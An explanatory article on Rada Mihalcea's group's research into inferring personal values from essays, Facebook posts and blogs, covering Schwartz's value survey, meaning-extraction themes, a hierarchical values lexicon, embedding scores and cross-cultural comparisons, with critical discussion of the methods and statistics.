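# Rada Mihalcea on inferring personal values from everyday text

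## Personal values and the first attempt to predict them from writing

Rada Mihalcea is a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who works on natural language processing, the study of how computers can analyze and produce human language. Between 2015 and 2019, Mihalcea and several colleagues tried to infer what people value from what they write. Steven Wilson, Mihalcea's doctoral student, wrote a dissertation on the project. Ryan Boyd and James Pennebaker, psychologists at the University of Texas at Austin, advised on the design of a new survey, and Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell contributed a large collection of Facebook posts. In *Values in Words* (2015), Boyd, Wilson and colleagues asked whether questionnaires or people's own language measure values better, and how each measure relates to what people do.

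A personal value is something a person considers desirable and important. Psychologists think values guide people's choices across situations. In *Natural Language Processing for Personal Values and Human Activities*, Wilson (2019) lists four features of values that researchers broadly agree on. First, people feel good when they act on a value and distressed when it is threatened. Second, values motivate action. Third, they carry over from home to work or school. Fourth, each person ranks them, so one usually takes precedence when two conflict. Values are more abstract than attitudes, which concern particular people or things. For example, someone who values honesty will probably dislike a dishonest politician and may vote against them.

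### Schwartz's ten values

Nobody can observe a value directly, so most researchers ask people to report their own. They usually use a questionnaire based on the theory of Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Schwartz derives ten basic values from three requirements that every society has to meet: the biological needs of individuals, coordination between people, and the survival of groups.

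| Value | What the person seeks | Broader group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-direction | To think and act independently | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Between openness and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
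| Security | Safety and stability | Conservation |
| Conformity | To avoid upsetting others or breaking norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | To keep the customs of a culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close by | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

The theory arranges these values in a circle, where neighboring values share a motive and opposite values conflict. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz gives the example of achievement and benevolence, since pursuing one's own success tends to get in the way of helping others. Stimulation likewise conflicts with tradition, because seeking novelty undermines old customs.

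The circle also yields a testable prediction. If religious people score highest on tradition and lowest on hedonism, then the link between religiosity and the other eight values should weaken step by step from tradition to hedonism along both sides of the circle. Schwartz reports evidence for this structure from samples in 67 nations. The division into ten values is less fundamental, because Schwartz treats the circle as a continuum, like a color wheel, that researchers may divide into as many values as they find useful. A later version of the theory has 19.

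### How the survey turns ratings into scores

The Schwartz Value Survey has 57 items, each an abstract term with a short gloss, such as "equality" or "wealth". Respondents read through a list, pick out the items that matter most and least to them, and then rate every item from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). A person's raw score for a value is the average rating of the items that belong to it. The researcher then centers the score:

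centered score = average rating of that value's items − average rating of all 57 items

Suppose one respondent averages 6 on the tradition items and 5.5 on the whole survey, while another averages 4 on tradition and 2.5 overall. Subtracting each person's overall average gives centered tradition scores of 0.5 and 1.5. The second respondent counts as more traditional, despite rating tradition lower, because those ratings are further above their overall average.

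Researchers usually center ratings because some people rate everything highly. Schwartz also argues that behavior depends on trade-offs between values, so researchers should measure their relative importance. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, point out that someone who rates all 57 items low may simply care less about guiding principles, and that centering erases this difference between people. A program that learns to predict centered scores can therefore, at best, learn the order of a person's priorities, but not how strongly the person holds them overall.

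The survey is also fairly noisy. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) reports an average reliability of .61 across the ten values, where reliability is how well the items for one value agree with each other and 1 is perfect. By the standard formula for measurement error, even a perfect measure of someone's values would then correlate with the survey score at only about .78. Schwartz also calls the survey "problematic" for online use because respondents have to read through lists before rating anything, and Mihalcea's team used online answers in both of its datasets.

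### The objection to a fixed list

Boyd and Wilson objected instead that whoever writes a questionnaire decides in advance which values it can find. Boyd and colleagues suggest that many people, if asked an open question about what guides their decisions, would say something like "to work hard" or "be a good mother". Such answers don't necessarily contradict the ten categories, but a score for benevolence or achievement omits their specifics.

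Schwartz reports that researchers in 18 countries added items they thought the survey lacked for their own culture. The new items correlated with the existing values as expected, and no eleventh value emerged. This is decent evidence that the ten categories are comprehensive, but it doesn't answer the team's objection, which is more that the categories are too broad than that any are missing. Two people with the same benevolence score can care about quite different things.

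The team also worried about how psychologists link values to behavior. Most studies compare one set of self-ratings with another, and the "behaviors" are often vague. Boyd and colleagues cite a scale that measures stimulation by asking people whether they change plans spontaneously. A correlation between two such scales may show only that people describe themselves consistently.

### Turning text into numbers

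To compare writing with survey scores, a program first has to convert the writing into numbers. The simplest way is to count words. If 4 of the 100 words in an essay belong to a list of empathy words, the essay scores 4% for empathy. The lists can come from psychologists, as in Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a widely used program with hand-made dictionaries of words that reflect mental processes. Researchers can instead count each common word separately and use a learning algorithm to find which words go with which scores. Either way, the program ignores word order, so "I never lie" and "I lie" both add one to the count for "lie".

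Counting words from a list also misses synonyms that aren't on it. Word embeddings avoid this problem. An embedding is a sequence of numbers, often a few hundred, that a program assigns to a word after processing a large body of text, so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. The numbers for "church" are close to those for "chapel" and far from those for "carburetor". The team used only counts in its first experiments and added embeddings later, with its lexicon of value words.

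### The two datasets

The first dataset is a survey that the team ran between May and July 2014 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. Each participant did three main tasks, in random order:

- write for at least six minutes about the central values that guide their life
- write for at least six minutes about everything they had done in the past seven days, from making the bed to skydiving
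- complete the Schwartz Value Survey

The team included items with an obvious right answer to catch careless respondents, and checked every essay by hand for coherence and plagiarism. That left 767 people, of whom 64.5% were women, 77.1% were white and 70% were between 26 and 54. The design suits its purpose because it provides a description of values, a description of behavior and a questionnaire score for each person. Its main limits are that the sample is narrow and that the descriptions of behavior include only what people chose to write down.

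The Facebook posts come from myPersonality, an app that Stillwell created in 2007 and later ran with Kosinski. Users took psychological tests and got their results immediately. Stillwell and Kosinski (2015) report in *myPersonality Project website* that six million people took one of the questionnaires before the app closed in 2012, and that about 40% of users chose to donate their Facebook data. Mihalcea's team had status updates from roughly 150,000 users, of whom 130,828 had written at least 200 words. Those who gave their age averaged 25. Only 1,260 had also taken the Schwartz survey, so any direct comparison of posts with survey scores uses about one percent of the collection.

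### Predicting survey scores from words

Wilson first treated the survey scores as accurate. For each of the ten values, he ranked everyone by score and divided the ranking into five equal groups. A program then predicted each person's group from their text alone. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

Wilson tried eleven standard learning methods on three kinds of input: counts of individual words, the LIWC categories, and a database of word properties such as how concrete a word is or how early children learn it. Wilson excluded a random tenth of the people from model selection and compared the methods on the rest by cross-validation, which means training on most of the data, testing on the remainder, and repeating until every part has been used for testing.

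He reports detailed results for one value, tradition, because more of the methods predicted it above chance than any other. Results for the other values varied, and for some the programs did no better than guessing. The figures below are therefore close to the best case.

| Text | Method | Right group (chance 20%) | Pairs of people in the wrong order (chance 50%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook posts, 1,260 users | Support vector machine | 27.4% | 41.8% |
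| Facebook posts, 1,260 users | Model tree | 23.7% | 43.2% |
| Essays, 767 people | Support vector machine | 32.9% | 37.5% |
| Essays, 767 people | Model tree | 38.0% | 33.5% |

A support vector machine finds the boundary that best separates the groups, while a model tree splits people by their word use and fits a separate equation to each branch. Plain word counts worked best on the Facebook posts, and the LIWC categories worked best on the essays. Combining all the inputs usually made the results worse, which is typical with hundreds of inputs and only about a thousand people to learn from.

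These numbers show a real but small signal. In the text, Wilson presents them as results on the held-out tenth, which would be 126 Facebook users and about 77 essay writers. With 77 people, the 95% margin of error around 38% is about 11 points either way. The table captions mention cross-validation instead, and the 27.4% for Facebook is identical to the cross-validation figure that Wilson gives earlier for the same model. For the essays, cross-validation on the larger part of the sample gave 29.4% and 28.1%, so about 29% is probably a fairer estimate than 38%.

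In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023), Peters and Matz gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the posts of 1,000 users from the same Facebook collection and asked for ratings on five personality traits. The ratings correlated with the users' own test scores at .29 on average, and the paper cites earlier models trained specifically for the task that reached .37. Wilson's 41.8% of misordered pairs for tradition corresponds to a correlation of roughly .25, if both sets of scores follow a bell curve. Facebook posts therefore revealed how much users valued tradition only a little less well than they revealed personality, though neither was easy to infer.

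### A poor measure or a poor standard

One explanation for the weak result is that text is a poor measure of values, because people don't write about everything they care about, especially on Facebook. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people chatted with a bot for about a month, and a language model then filled in a newer Schwartz questionnaire on each person's behalf. One participant rated the security of his country 5 out of 6, but the model gave it 2 because the subject had never come up.

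The other explanation is that the survey is a poor standard, so a program could infer someone's values correctly and still be marked wrong. Yun and colleagues found cases of this too. One participant realized that she had misread some of the survey questions, and another thought that Koreans like herself tend to pick the middle of any scale.

Wilson and his colleagues leaned toward blaming the survey because of the essays. Off-topic writing might explain the failure on Facebook, but the essay writers had spent several minutes describing their most important values, and the programs still could infer little about their survey results. Wilson concluded that the values people naturally talk about are only weakly related to those the survey measures.

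The experiment doesn't establish that conclusion. Crude word counts, a few hundred training examples and a noisy survey would also produce a weak result, even if essays and survey reflected exactly the same values. Better tools may improve the match somewhat. In Yun and colleagues' study, the model's scores correlated with people's own at about .58. The comparison is loose because that figure is an aggregate across values, and part of the correlation may arise because most people rank kindness above power. When shown both charts without labels, 75% of the participants preferred the one from their own survey answers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the questionnaire misses what matters to people.

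Readers also disagree about which values a text expresses. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) asked 1,079 people which Schwartz values they saw in social media posts and found little agreement. These raters judged what a post expresses, which is not the same as what its author holds, but anyone who wants to replace the survey with a reading of the text still has to decide whose reading to use.

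Wilson used behavior to judge which measure of values was better. If values guide action, the better measure should better predict what people do, and the essays about the past week made that comparison possible. This required a set of values that did not come from Schwartz, so the team went back to the 767 values essays and extracted value themes from their words.

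## How value themes and the values lexicon are built and scored

The team extracted its themes with the meaning extraction method, which Pennebaker and fellow psychologist Cindy Chung introduced in 2008 to study how people describe themselves. The method groups words that tend to appear in the same texts, so researchers don't have to name the topics in advance. If people who write "honest" also tend to write "trust" and "lie", the three words probably concern one topic.

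### From essays to themes

Wilson describes the standard procedure, which runs as follows:

1. A program reduces each word to its base form, so "lies" and "lied" both become "lie". It then drops function words such as "the" and "of", along with any word that appears in fewer than 5% of the texts.
2. The program marks each remaining word as present (1) or absent (0) in each text. Someone who writes "family" ten times gets the same 1 as someone who writes it once.
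3. It calculates how strongly each pair of words correlates across the texts, and then runs a principal components analysis. This finds a small number of components, each a weighted mix of words, that together account for as much of the variation in word use as possible. A word's weight on a component is its loading.
4. It rotates the components to make them easier to interpret.
5. A word joins a theme if its loading is at least .20. A word with a loading below −.20 counts as the theme's opposite.

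The rotation in step 4 is necessary because many words initially have moderate loadings on several components. The team used a standard rotation called varimax, which looks for a solution where each component has a few large loadings and many close to zero. It does so by maximizing this quantity, summed over all the components:

average of loading⁴ − (average of loading²)²

Each average is over all the words, so the quantity is the variance of the squared loadings. After rotation, a word that had loaded .5 on each of two components might load .7 on one and 0 on the other.

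Boyd and colleagues obtained 16 themes from the values essays. Some have no counterpart in Schwartz's list. For example, one religious theme includes "God", "faith" and "church", and another includes "belief", "wrong", "religion" and "problem".

Researchers still have to decide how many themes to keep, usually by looking for the most interpretable set, and they name the themes themselves. Boyd and colleagues report that a different number of themes would not have changed their conclusions. The method doesn't need a list of values written by psychologists, but because it drops rare words, it mostly finds values that are common in the sample. With 767 essays, a word has to appear in at least 39 of them, so a value that only 20 people wrote about is unlikely to produce a theme, however much it matters to those 20.

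### The example of Participant Z

To score an essay, the program counts words:

theme score = (words in the theme − words opposed to the theme) ÷ all words in the essay

Boyd and colleagues illustrate the scoring with a respondent they call Participant Z, who wrote 84 words about staying on good moral terms with everyone, socializing, working hard, earning money honestly and keeping a positive attitude. Four of those words belong to the Work theme, so the Work score is 4 ÷ 84, or 4.76%. The sample average was 1.10%.

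Z's Schwartz scores look flatter. After centering, they run from −1.72 for power to 0.88 for self-direction, with hedonism at 0.61, tradition at 0.28 and the other six between −0.32 and 0.08. Achievement, probably the closest of the ten to hard work, is at 0.03, almost exactly Z's average rating. Boyd and colleagues argue that the survey reveals little about what Z values, while the theme scores give fairly strong indications.

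Tracing the scores back to the words makes the example less convincing. Boyd and colleagues list five example words for each theme, and those words are enough to explain Z's score on the themes below.

| Theme | Participant Z | Sample average | Words in Z's essay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth | 5.95% | 2.48% | life (3 times), live (2 times) |
| Work | 4.76% | 1.10% | best (2 times), work, hard |
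| Social | 3.57% | 3.43% | life (3 times) |
| Openness | 2.38% | 1.12% | happy, positive |
| Honesty | 1.19% | 0.86% | honest |

Z tries their best to stay positive and hopes for the best, so neither use of "best" has much to do with work. Without those two words, the Work score would be 2.38%, still twice the average. Growth, Z's highest score, comes entirely from "life" and "live", although Z doesn't mention learning or growing. The same three uses of "life" make up the whole Social score, because a word can belong to more than one theme.

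Scores from such a short essay are also very noisy. One word adds 1.19 percentage points to a theme's score, and for 11 of the 16 themes that alone is enough to put Z above the sample average. Boyd and colleagues give sample averages for the themes but not for the Schwartz survey scores, so a reader can't tell whether 0.88 for self-direction is unusual.

Across all 767 people, theme scores correlated only weakly with Schwartz value scores. People who used more words from the positive religious theme scored higher on tradition and lower on self-direction, and people who wrote more about honesty scored slightly higher on benevolence. But most of the correlations that Boyd and colleagues report are between .1 and .2 in size. The Work theme had no correlation as large as .1 with any Schwartz value, including achievement. Boyd and colleagues draw the same conclusion as Wilson did from the prediction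 experiment, but scores that depend on one or two words would correlate weakly with almost anything.

### Building the lexicon

Themes also depend on the essays that produced them, so a researcher who wants to study, say, attitudes to siblings has to hope that a suitable theme emerges. Wilson, Shen and Mihalcea (2018), in *Building and Validating Hierarchical Lexicons with a Case Study on Personal Values*, instead built a reusable lexicon of value words, arranged as a tree. Yiting Shen was a colleague at Michigan. They collected the first words, or seeds, from four sources:

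- text-message surveys of 500 people each in Kenya, the Philippines, and Trinidad and Tobago, who named the three values most important to them
- online surveys of 500 people each in the United States and India, who also named three values
- longer values essays from the United States and India, from which the team took every word or two-word phrase that occurred at least ten times
- a list of 50 values by John Templeton, whose foundation helped fund the research

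Many people gave the same answers. After removing duplicates and correcting spelling, the team had 376 words and phrases.

A program then made a first draft of the tree. It gave each term a word embedding, averaging the embeddings of the individual words for a phrase, and calculated the distance between every pair of terms. It joined the two closest terms, then the next closest terms or groups, until all 376 were in one tree with the seeds as its leaves.

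Embeddings only approximate meaning, so the team paid workers on Mechanical Turk to correct the draft, one branch at a time, starting with the smallest. Each worker saw a few boxes arranged in columns, each box holding up to ten related terms, and dragged the boxes into the groups that seemed most logical. For example, if "harmony" was in the same column as "unity", a worker could move it next to "service". Five workers sorted each branch, and the team accepted an arrangement if more than half of them chose it. Otherwise, five more workers sorted the branch, and the team used the most common arrangement, breaking ties at random.

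On average, 53% of workers chose the accepted arrangement. This isn't strong agreement, especially as the accepted arrangement is by definition the most popular one. Three boxes can be grouped in five ways, and if workers sorted them at random, the most popular arrangement would get about 40% of the votes. Chance agreement is lower for larger branches. The team had to break a tie in 11% of cases, some of which had no obvious right answer. For example, three workers put "daughter" with "girlfriend" and "wife", which groups the words by gender. Three others put "girlfriend" and "wife" with "husband" and "spouse" and left "daughter" separate, which groups them by type of relationship.

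The workers also named the groups, but Wilson found many of the names poor and replaced them by hand. He moved a few branches as well, because workers who saw only one part of the tree could not notice that two distant parts belonged together.

Finally, a program added words missing from the seeds. For each branch, it averaged the embeddings of all its seeds and listed the 100 words with the most similar embeddings. It then added words in order of similarity, with a rule to stop unrelated branches from getting the same words. Suppose "nurse" is on the lists for both Health and Career. If its embedding is closer to Health, Health gets the word and Career stops expanding at that point, even if suitable words remain further down its list. The rule doesn't apply when one branch contains the other, since a word about siblings should also count as a word about family.

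The main advantage of arranging the lexicon as a tree is that a user can choose any point in it and get a category of all the words below, without writing a new list. "Relationships" includes the words for family as well as "buddy" and "coworker", while "Siblings" is much narrower. On a Reddit forum about family, 7.2% of words belonged to Relationships and 5.6% to Family. The team recommends a set of 50 categories for general use.

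### Testing the categories

Wilson first tested the categories on 11 Reddit forums, and most gave sensible scores. Religion made up 6.3% of the words on a Christian forum and less than 1% on each of the others, and Wealth made up 5.3% on a forum about money. Society was less informative, scoring between 2% and 5% on every forum and highest on one about love.

The next test checked whether the words in a category belong together. Judges saw five words from one category and an intruder from another, and each judge picked the two words that seemed most out of place. Their picks included the intruder 81% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing.

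A third test used whole Reddit posts, because a list of related words can still be a poor measure. Ten judges saw two posts and the name of a category, and chose the post that better expressed it. One post was always among the five with the highest scores for that category. The other was among the five lowest in the easier version, and came from the middle of the ranking in the harder version. Wilson repeated each test five times per category.

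| Category | Included the intruder (chance 33%) | Easier post test (chance 50%) | Harder post test (chance 50%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Siblings | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Religion | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Wealth | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Honesty | 94% | 67% | 78% |
| Perseverance | 94% | 68% | 23% |
| Justice | 82% | 43% | 39% |
| Helping others | 86% | 36% | 31% |
| Respect | 36% | 11% | 48% |
| Society | 68% | 7% | 54% |
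| Average of 48 categories | 81% | 72% | 67% |

Wilson's dissertation gives the last two averages the other way round, with 66% for the easier test and 72% for the harder one. But its results for the 48 individual categories average 72% and 67% respectively, so the printed averages are evidently swapped.

The results vary widely by category. On the harder test, 15 of the 48 categories did no better than chance. The lexicon works well for concrete topics such as siblings, religion and money, but is much less reliable for several of the more abstract moral values, including justice and helping others. Honesty and forgiveness are partial exceptions. For Respect and Society, judges in the easier test nearly always preferred the post with the *low* score. With only five trials per category, a few odd posts could explain some of this, but researchers shouldn't rely on either category without further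 checks.

The results for perseverance and helping others also show why the test with whole posts matters. Judges easily spotted the intruder in both categories, so the words in each belong together. But posts that contained many of those words didn't seem to be about perseverance or helping others. Wilson suggested that unreliable categories such as Work-ethic and Order may need to be removed, but both were still in the set the team used in 2019.

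### Two ways to score a text

Wilson's tests scored posts by counting words:

word-frequency score = words in the text that belong to the category ÷ all words in the text

Shen, Wilson and Mihalcea, in *Measuring Personal Values in Cross-Cultural User-Generated Content* (2019), list several problems with matching words against a lexicon, besides missed synonyms. New words keep appearing, so any list goes out of date. Some lexicons use patterns such as "happi*" to match "happiness" and "happily", but these can also match unrelated words. Some words have several meanings, so "father" may refer to a parent or a priest. Such errors matter most in short texts, where one wrong match can change the score a lot.

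Shen and colleagues therefore tried an embedding score, using a method called Distributed Dictionary Representation. A program averages the embeddings of all the words in a category to get one list of numbers, C, and does the same for all the words in the text to get another, D. It then compares the two:

embedding score = (C · D) ÷ (|C| × |D|)

To calculate C · D, the program multiplies each number in C by the corresponding number in D and adds up the results. |C| and |D| are the lengths of C and D when treated as arrows in space. The score is the cosine of the angle between the arrows, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. With only two numbers per word, C might be (0.8, 0.6) and D (0.6, 0.8). Both arrows have length 1, so the score is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96.

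The embedding score captures related words that word counts miss. If the religion category lacks "pastor" and "baptized", the sentence "the pastor baptized our twins" gets a word-frequency score of zero. Its embedding score would still be fairly high, because "pastor" and "baptized" have embeddings close to those of "church" and "pray". Shen and colleagues took their embeddings from FastText, a model that also uses parts of words, so it can produce embeddings for words that were not in its training data.

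When Shen and colleagues repeated the tests with Reddit posts, agreement with the judges rose from 67% with the word-frequency score to 81% with the embedding score on the harder test, and from 72% to 98% on the easier one. The judges probably rated the two methods in separate rounds, since the word-frequency figures match the category averages in Wilson's dissertation, but the improvement is too large for that to matter much. The tests only used posts at the top, middle and bottom of each ranking, so they don't show how well the embedding score separates two ordinary posts that differ slightly.

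The embedding score doesn't distinguish between a word's meanings, since "father" gets the same embedding in every sentence. To do that, Shen and colleagues built a separate method that compares the words around each match with example sentences from WordNet, a database of word meanings. In a set of texts with labeled meanings, 115 of 1,419 matches were unrelated to values, and the method identified 74 of them. But it barely changed how the Reddit posts ranked, so the team left it out of its later analysis.

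Word-frequency scores remain easier to check than embedding scores. Anyone can find the four words behind Participant Z's Work score and decide that two of them shouldn't count, whereas an embedding score depends on every word in the text at once. But counting is nearly useless for very short texts. *Predicting Human Activities from User-Generated Content* (2019), another paper from the project, estimates values from the profiles people write on social media. Counting words in a profile of a sentence or two would give most of the 50 categories a zero, so the paper uses the embedding score, which gives a usable number for every category.

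Both scores measure what a text is about, and the judges only had to say which post better expressed a topic. A post by someone who has cut off their parents could score as highly for Family as one by someone devoted to theirs. Shen and colleagues recommend using personal writing, such as blogs, where value words are more likely to reflect the author's own beliefs.

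## What the inferred values reveal about behavior and culture

Boyd, Wilson and their colleagues tested whether the value themes predict behavior better than the Schwartz survey does. They applied the meaning extraction method to the 767 essays about the past week and obtained 27 behavior themes, such as chores, gaming, pet care and yard work. They correlated each behavior theme with the ten Schwartz scores and the 16 value themes, and counted a link wherever the correlation was at least .1 in either direction (R² ≥ .01).

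Of the 27 behavior themes, six were linked to at least one score on the Schwartz survey, and 14 were linked to at least one value theme. Only relaxation and meetings were linked to the survey alone. Boyd and colleagues concluded that people's own descriptions of their values predict everyday behavior better than the survey does.

### Whether text beats the questionnaire

Most of these links are very weak. An R² of .01 means a value score accounts for 1% of the variation in how much people wrote about a behavior. If both scores follow a bell curve, someone above the median on the value will be above the median on the behavior about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A few links reached an R² of .04, which raises the figure to about 56%.

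Counting behavior themes also favors the text, because there were more value themes than Schwartz values, and so more chances of a link.

| | Schwartz scores | Value themes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of scores per person | 10 | 16 |
| Possible pairs with a behavior theme | 270 | 432 |
| Links expected by luck | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Links found | 15 | about 25 |
| Links as a share of possible pairs | 5.6% | about 6% |
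| Behavior themes with at least one link | 6 | 14 |

Chance explains only a small part of either result. But a given Schwartz score was about as likely as a given value theme to correlate with a behavior. The main difference is that the 15 survey correlations involved only six behavior themes, while the text correlations were more spread out.

The value themes cover a wider range of behaviors than Schwartz's values, partly because of how the two sets of scores work. Neighboring values on Schwartz's circle tend to rise and fall together, so a behavior that correlates with one often correlates with several. The rotation step in the meaning extraction method instead produces themes that overlap as little as possible. The wider range is useful, but it doesn't mean the themes measure values more accurately.

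The text also had an advantage over the survey, because the value themes and behavior themes both came from the same person's writing. The words "money" and "spend" count toward both the value theme Indulgence and the behavior theme Fiscal Concerns, and "child" counts toward both Family Growth and Family Care. Someone who uses these words often will score higher on both themes, whatever they value. Boyd and colleagues report removing shared words only in their later Facebook analysis. Even without shared words, a fluent or formal writer may favor certain themes in both essays.

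The team had the data for a fairer test, because participants also completed a closed questionnaire about their recent behavior. Boyd and colleagues mention in a footnote that the answers matched the essays very closely, which is some reassurance that the essays describe behavior reasonably well. Correlating those answers with the value themes and the Schwartz scores would have largely removed the text's advantage, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

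Questionnaire scores also correlate better with behavior when researchers choose behaviors that ought to express each value. Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, found strong relationships for stimulation and tradition, moderate ones for hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction, and only marginal ones for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence. Boyd and colleagues would object that choosing behaviors to fit the theory biases the test in its favor. But their own test is biased against the theory, because it includes behaviors, such as mowing the lawn, that there is little reason to expect any theory of values to predict.

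### The Facebook replication

Boyd and colleagues repeated the analysis with the posts of 130,828 Facebook users. They extracted 30 new themes, including sports, swearing, severe weather and the online game FarmVille. They then scored each user's posts for the 16 value themes from the essays. To avoid inflating the correlations, they removed words that also belonged to a value theme from the Facebook themes.

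The value themes were again linked to many more topics than the Schwartz scores were. Wilson's examples are eating and cooking, friendship, and recreation planning, which correlated with several value themes but with no Schwartz value. The Schwartz values of benevolence, power, self-direction and universalism were not linked to any Facebook theme.

With so many users, the correlations found in the text are very unlikely to be due to chance. But the shared source is a bigger problem here than in the essays, because the value scores and the behavior scores came from the same posts. Someone who posts about church will probably write "God", which counts toward a value theme, and "Jesus" or "worship", which count toward the Facebook theme Religiosity. Removing shared words doesn't solve this, because the two lists contain different words for the same topic. A correlation between the two themes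 may show little more than that people who write about religion use several religious words.

Many of the Facebook themes aren't behaviors either. Boyd and colleagues note that topics such as privacy, national issues and illness reflect what users were thinking about. The replication is good evidence that value words appear alongside predictable topics on Facebook, but weak evidence that they predict what users do.

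### American and Indian writers

The original essays came from Americans, so the links might not hold elsewhere. Wilson, Mihalcea and colleagues (2016), in *Disentangling Topic Models*, gave the same writing tasks to people in India and compared 551 writers from each country. They pooled the essays and extracted 15 value themes and 21 behavior themes.

The two samples differed in more than nationality. Women made up 63% of the Americans but only 35% of the Indians, and the Americans were generally older. The team therefore fitted an equation for each theme that separates the effect of country from those of gender and age:

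relative theme score = b₀ + b₁ × country + b₂ × gender + b₃ × age + error

The relative score is a writer's theme score divided by the average for all writers. Country is coded as 0 for the United States and 1 for India, so a b₁ of .15 would mean that Indians scored higher on the theme than Americans of the same age and gender, by 15% of the overall average.

Americans wrote more about hard work and respect for others, while Indians wrote more about problem solving, rule following, principles and optimism. Gender was most strongly related to family, which women mentioned more often than men. Country was related to most of the themes, and to more of them than gender or age was. However, the analysis doesn't account for education or fluency in English, and either could affect the words people choose to describe their values.

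The team then removed all shared words and looked for links between values and behaviors in each country separately. People who wrote more about family as a value also wrote more about child care, the only link that held in both countries. Hard work was linked to chores among Americans, but to home leisure and media consumption among Indians. Americans who wrote about achievement were more likely to mention grooming, and Indians who wrote about honesty were more likely to mention going out.

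Wilson and colleagues interpret this as evidence that culture changes how values relate to behavior, but many of the links may be noise. The team shuffled the scores 10,000 times to see how large a correlation could arise by chance, and counted an actual correlation as significant if it was more extreme than 95% of the shuffled ones. About 5% of unrelated pairs would pass this test. The 15 value themes and 21 behavior themes form 315 pairs, so chance alone would produce about 16 links per country. The paper reports no more than about 20 for either country.

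The two countries shared one pair, about as many as two random sets of 16 pairs would. The link between family and child care is plausible enough that it is probably real. But overlap this small would be expected if most of the other links were due to chance, so it is weak evidence that hard work really leads to chores in one country and television in the other.

A larger collection of blog posts gave somewhat more consistent results. The team sampled 1,000 posts a month from each country between January 2010 and September 2015. In both countries, posts with more Christian vocabulary, such as "Jesus" and "saint", also had more words from the value themes for religion, honesty and experiences. Other links again appeared in only one country. For example, posts about the environment had more words about respecting others, but only in the American blogs.

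The differences in how often people mention each theme are better supported than the differences in links, and they matter to anyone who reuses the themes. Wilson, Mihalcea and colleagues (2016) warn in *Cultural influences on the measurement of personal values through words* that a model developed in one culture may have unforeseen consequences when used in another.

### Blogs from 13 countries

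Shen and colleagues used the values lexicon to extend the comparison to 13 countries. They collected English-language blog posts from Blogger and kept only those containing the word "I", which were more likely to be personal. For each post, they calculated embedding scores for the lexicon's 50 categories. They averaged the scores for each author and then for each country, so that a few prolific bloggers couldn't dominate the result.

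Bloggers in Nigeria wrote relatively more about marriage and responsibility, and those in the Philippines and Singapore wrote more about life and gratitude. But Nigerian blogs scored high in every category, while Indian and Pakistani blogs scored low overall. Shen and colleagues suggest that bloggers in some countries write more about value-related topics in general. A country's high score for one category may therefore reflect how people there use blogs more than how they rank that value against others.

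The team checked the scores against the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries the same questions about their beliefs and circumstances. It covered nine of the 13 countries. The team matched ten survey results with lexicon categories and calculated the correlation across countries for each pair.

Religion gave the clearest match. Countries whose bloggers scored higher for religion had more people who reported belonging to a church or other religious organization. Several other pairs of measures had little relationship, and two ran opposite to what one might expect. In countries with high security scores, people felt less secure in their neighborhoods. In countries with high trust scores, fewer people said most others can be trusted.

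Shen and colleagues suggest that people write more about values that are under threat. Someone in a dangerous neighborhood has more reason to mention security than someone in a safe one, who may take it for granted. This fits Schwartz's view that situations can activate relevant values. It is also consistent with the lexicon, because the survey asked whether people feel secure, not how much they value security, and people who feel unsafe may well value it more.

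The explanation is plausible but untested. With only nine countries, a correlation has to reach about .67 to be statistically significant, and a single unusual country can change it a lot. Nigeria scored high on religion, security and trust. If Nigerians also report high religious membership and low security, that one country could produce much of the pattern, even if the theory about threatened values is wrong. English-language bloggers may also differ a lot from the rest of the population, especially in countries such as Pakistan and Tanzania. A better test would follow the same writers before and after their circumstances changed.

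Later studies of social media have also had mixed results. In *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024) trained one model to detect whether a Reddit post concerns each Schwartz value and another to detect whether the post is for or against it. The first model alone would have been misleading, since the forums with the highest scores for tradition included both r/religion and r/atheism. The second model partly solves this problem, though judging stance is hard even for people. Two annotators who labeled 200 posts and comments reached only moderate agreement before discussing their differences.

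Borenstein and colleagues found that tradition was more prominent in forums for conservative US states, but they present their method as a way to complement surveys, not replace them. They also cite Havaldar and colleagues, who applied a lexicon to tweets and found no correlation with survey data. The match for religion in the 13-country study is probably an unusually easy case, because religion has a distinctive vocabulary and people who practice it often write about it.

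### Predicting activities

The correlations between essays leave open whether inferred values help to predict what a particular person will do. To study this, the team first needed a way to compare activities, because people can describe the same activity in countless ways. Wilson and Mihalcea (2017), in *Measuring Semantic Relations between Human Activities*, collected 1,000 pairs of activity phrases and asked people to rate each pair on four scales:

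- similarity, or how close the two activities are to being the same
- relatedness, or how strongly they are connected
- motivational alignment, or how far people do them for the same reasons
- perceived actor congruence, or how far one would expect the same person to do both

Of the four scales, motivational alignment is the most relevant to values. For example, jogging and eating salad are different activities, but people often do both for their health. The other three scales could miss that connection.

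The team then adjusted a program that converts each phrase into a list of numbers, so that pairs of phrases with high ratings got similar lists. In Wilson's dissertation, the best version's scores correlated with human ratings at .69 for motivation, .72 for relatedness and .57 for whether the same person would do both. For relatedness, people agreed with each other only slightly more, at .77.

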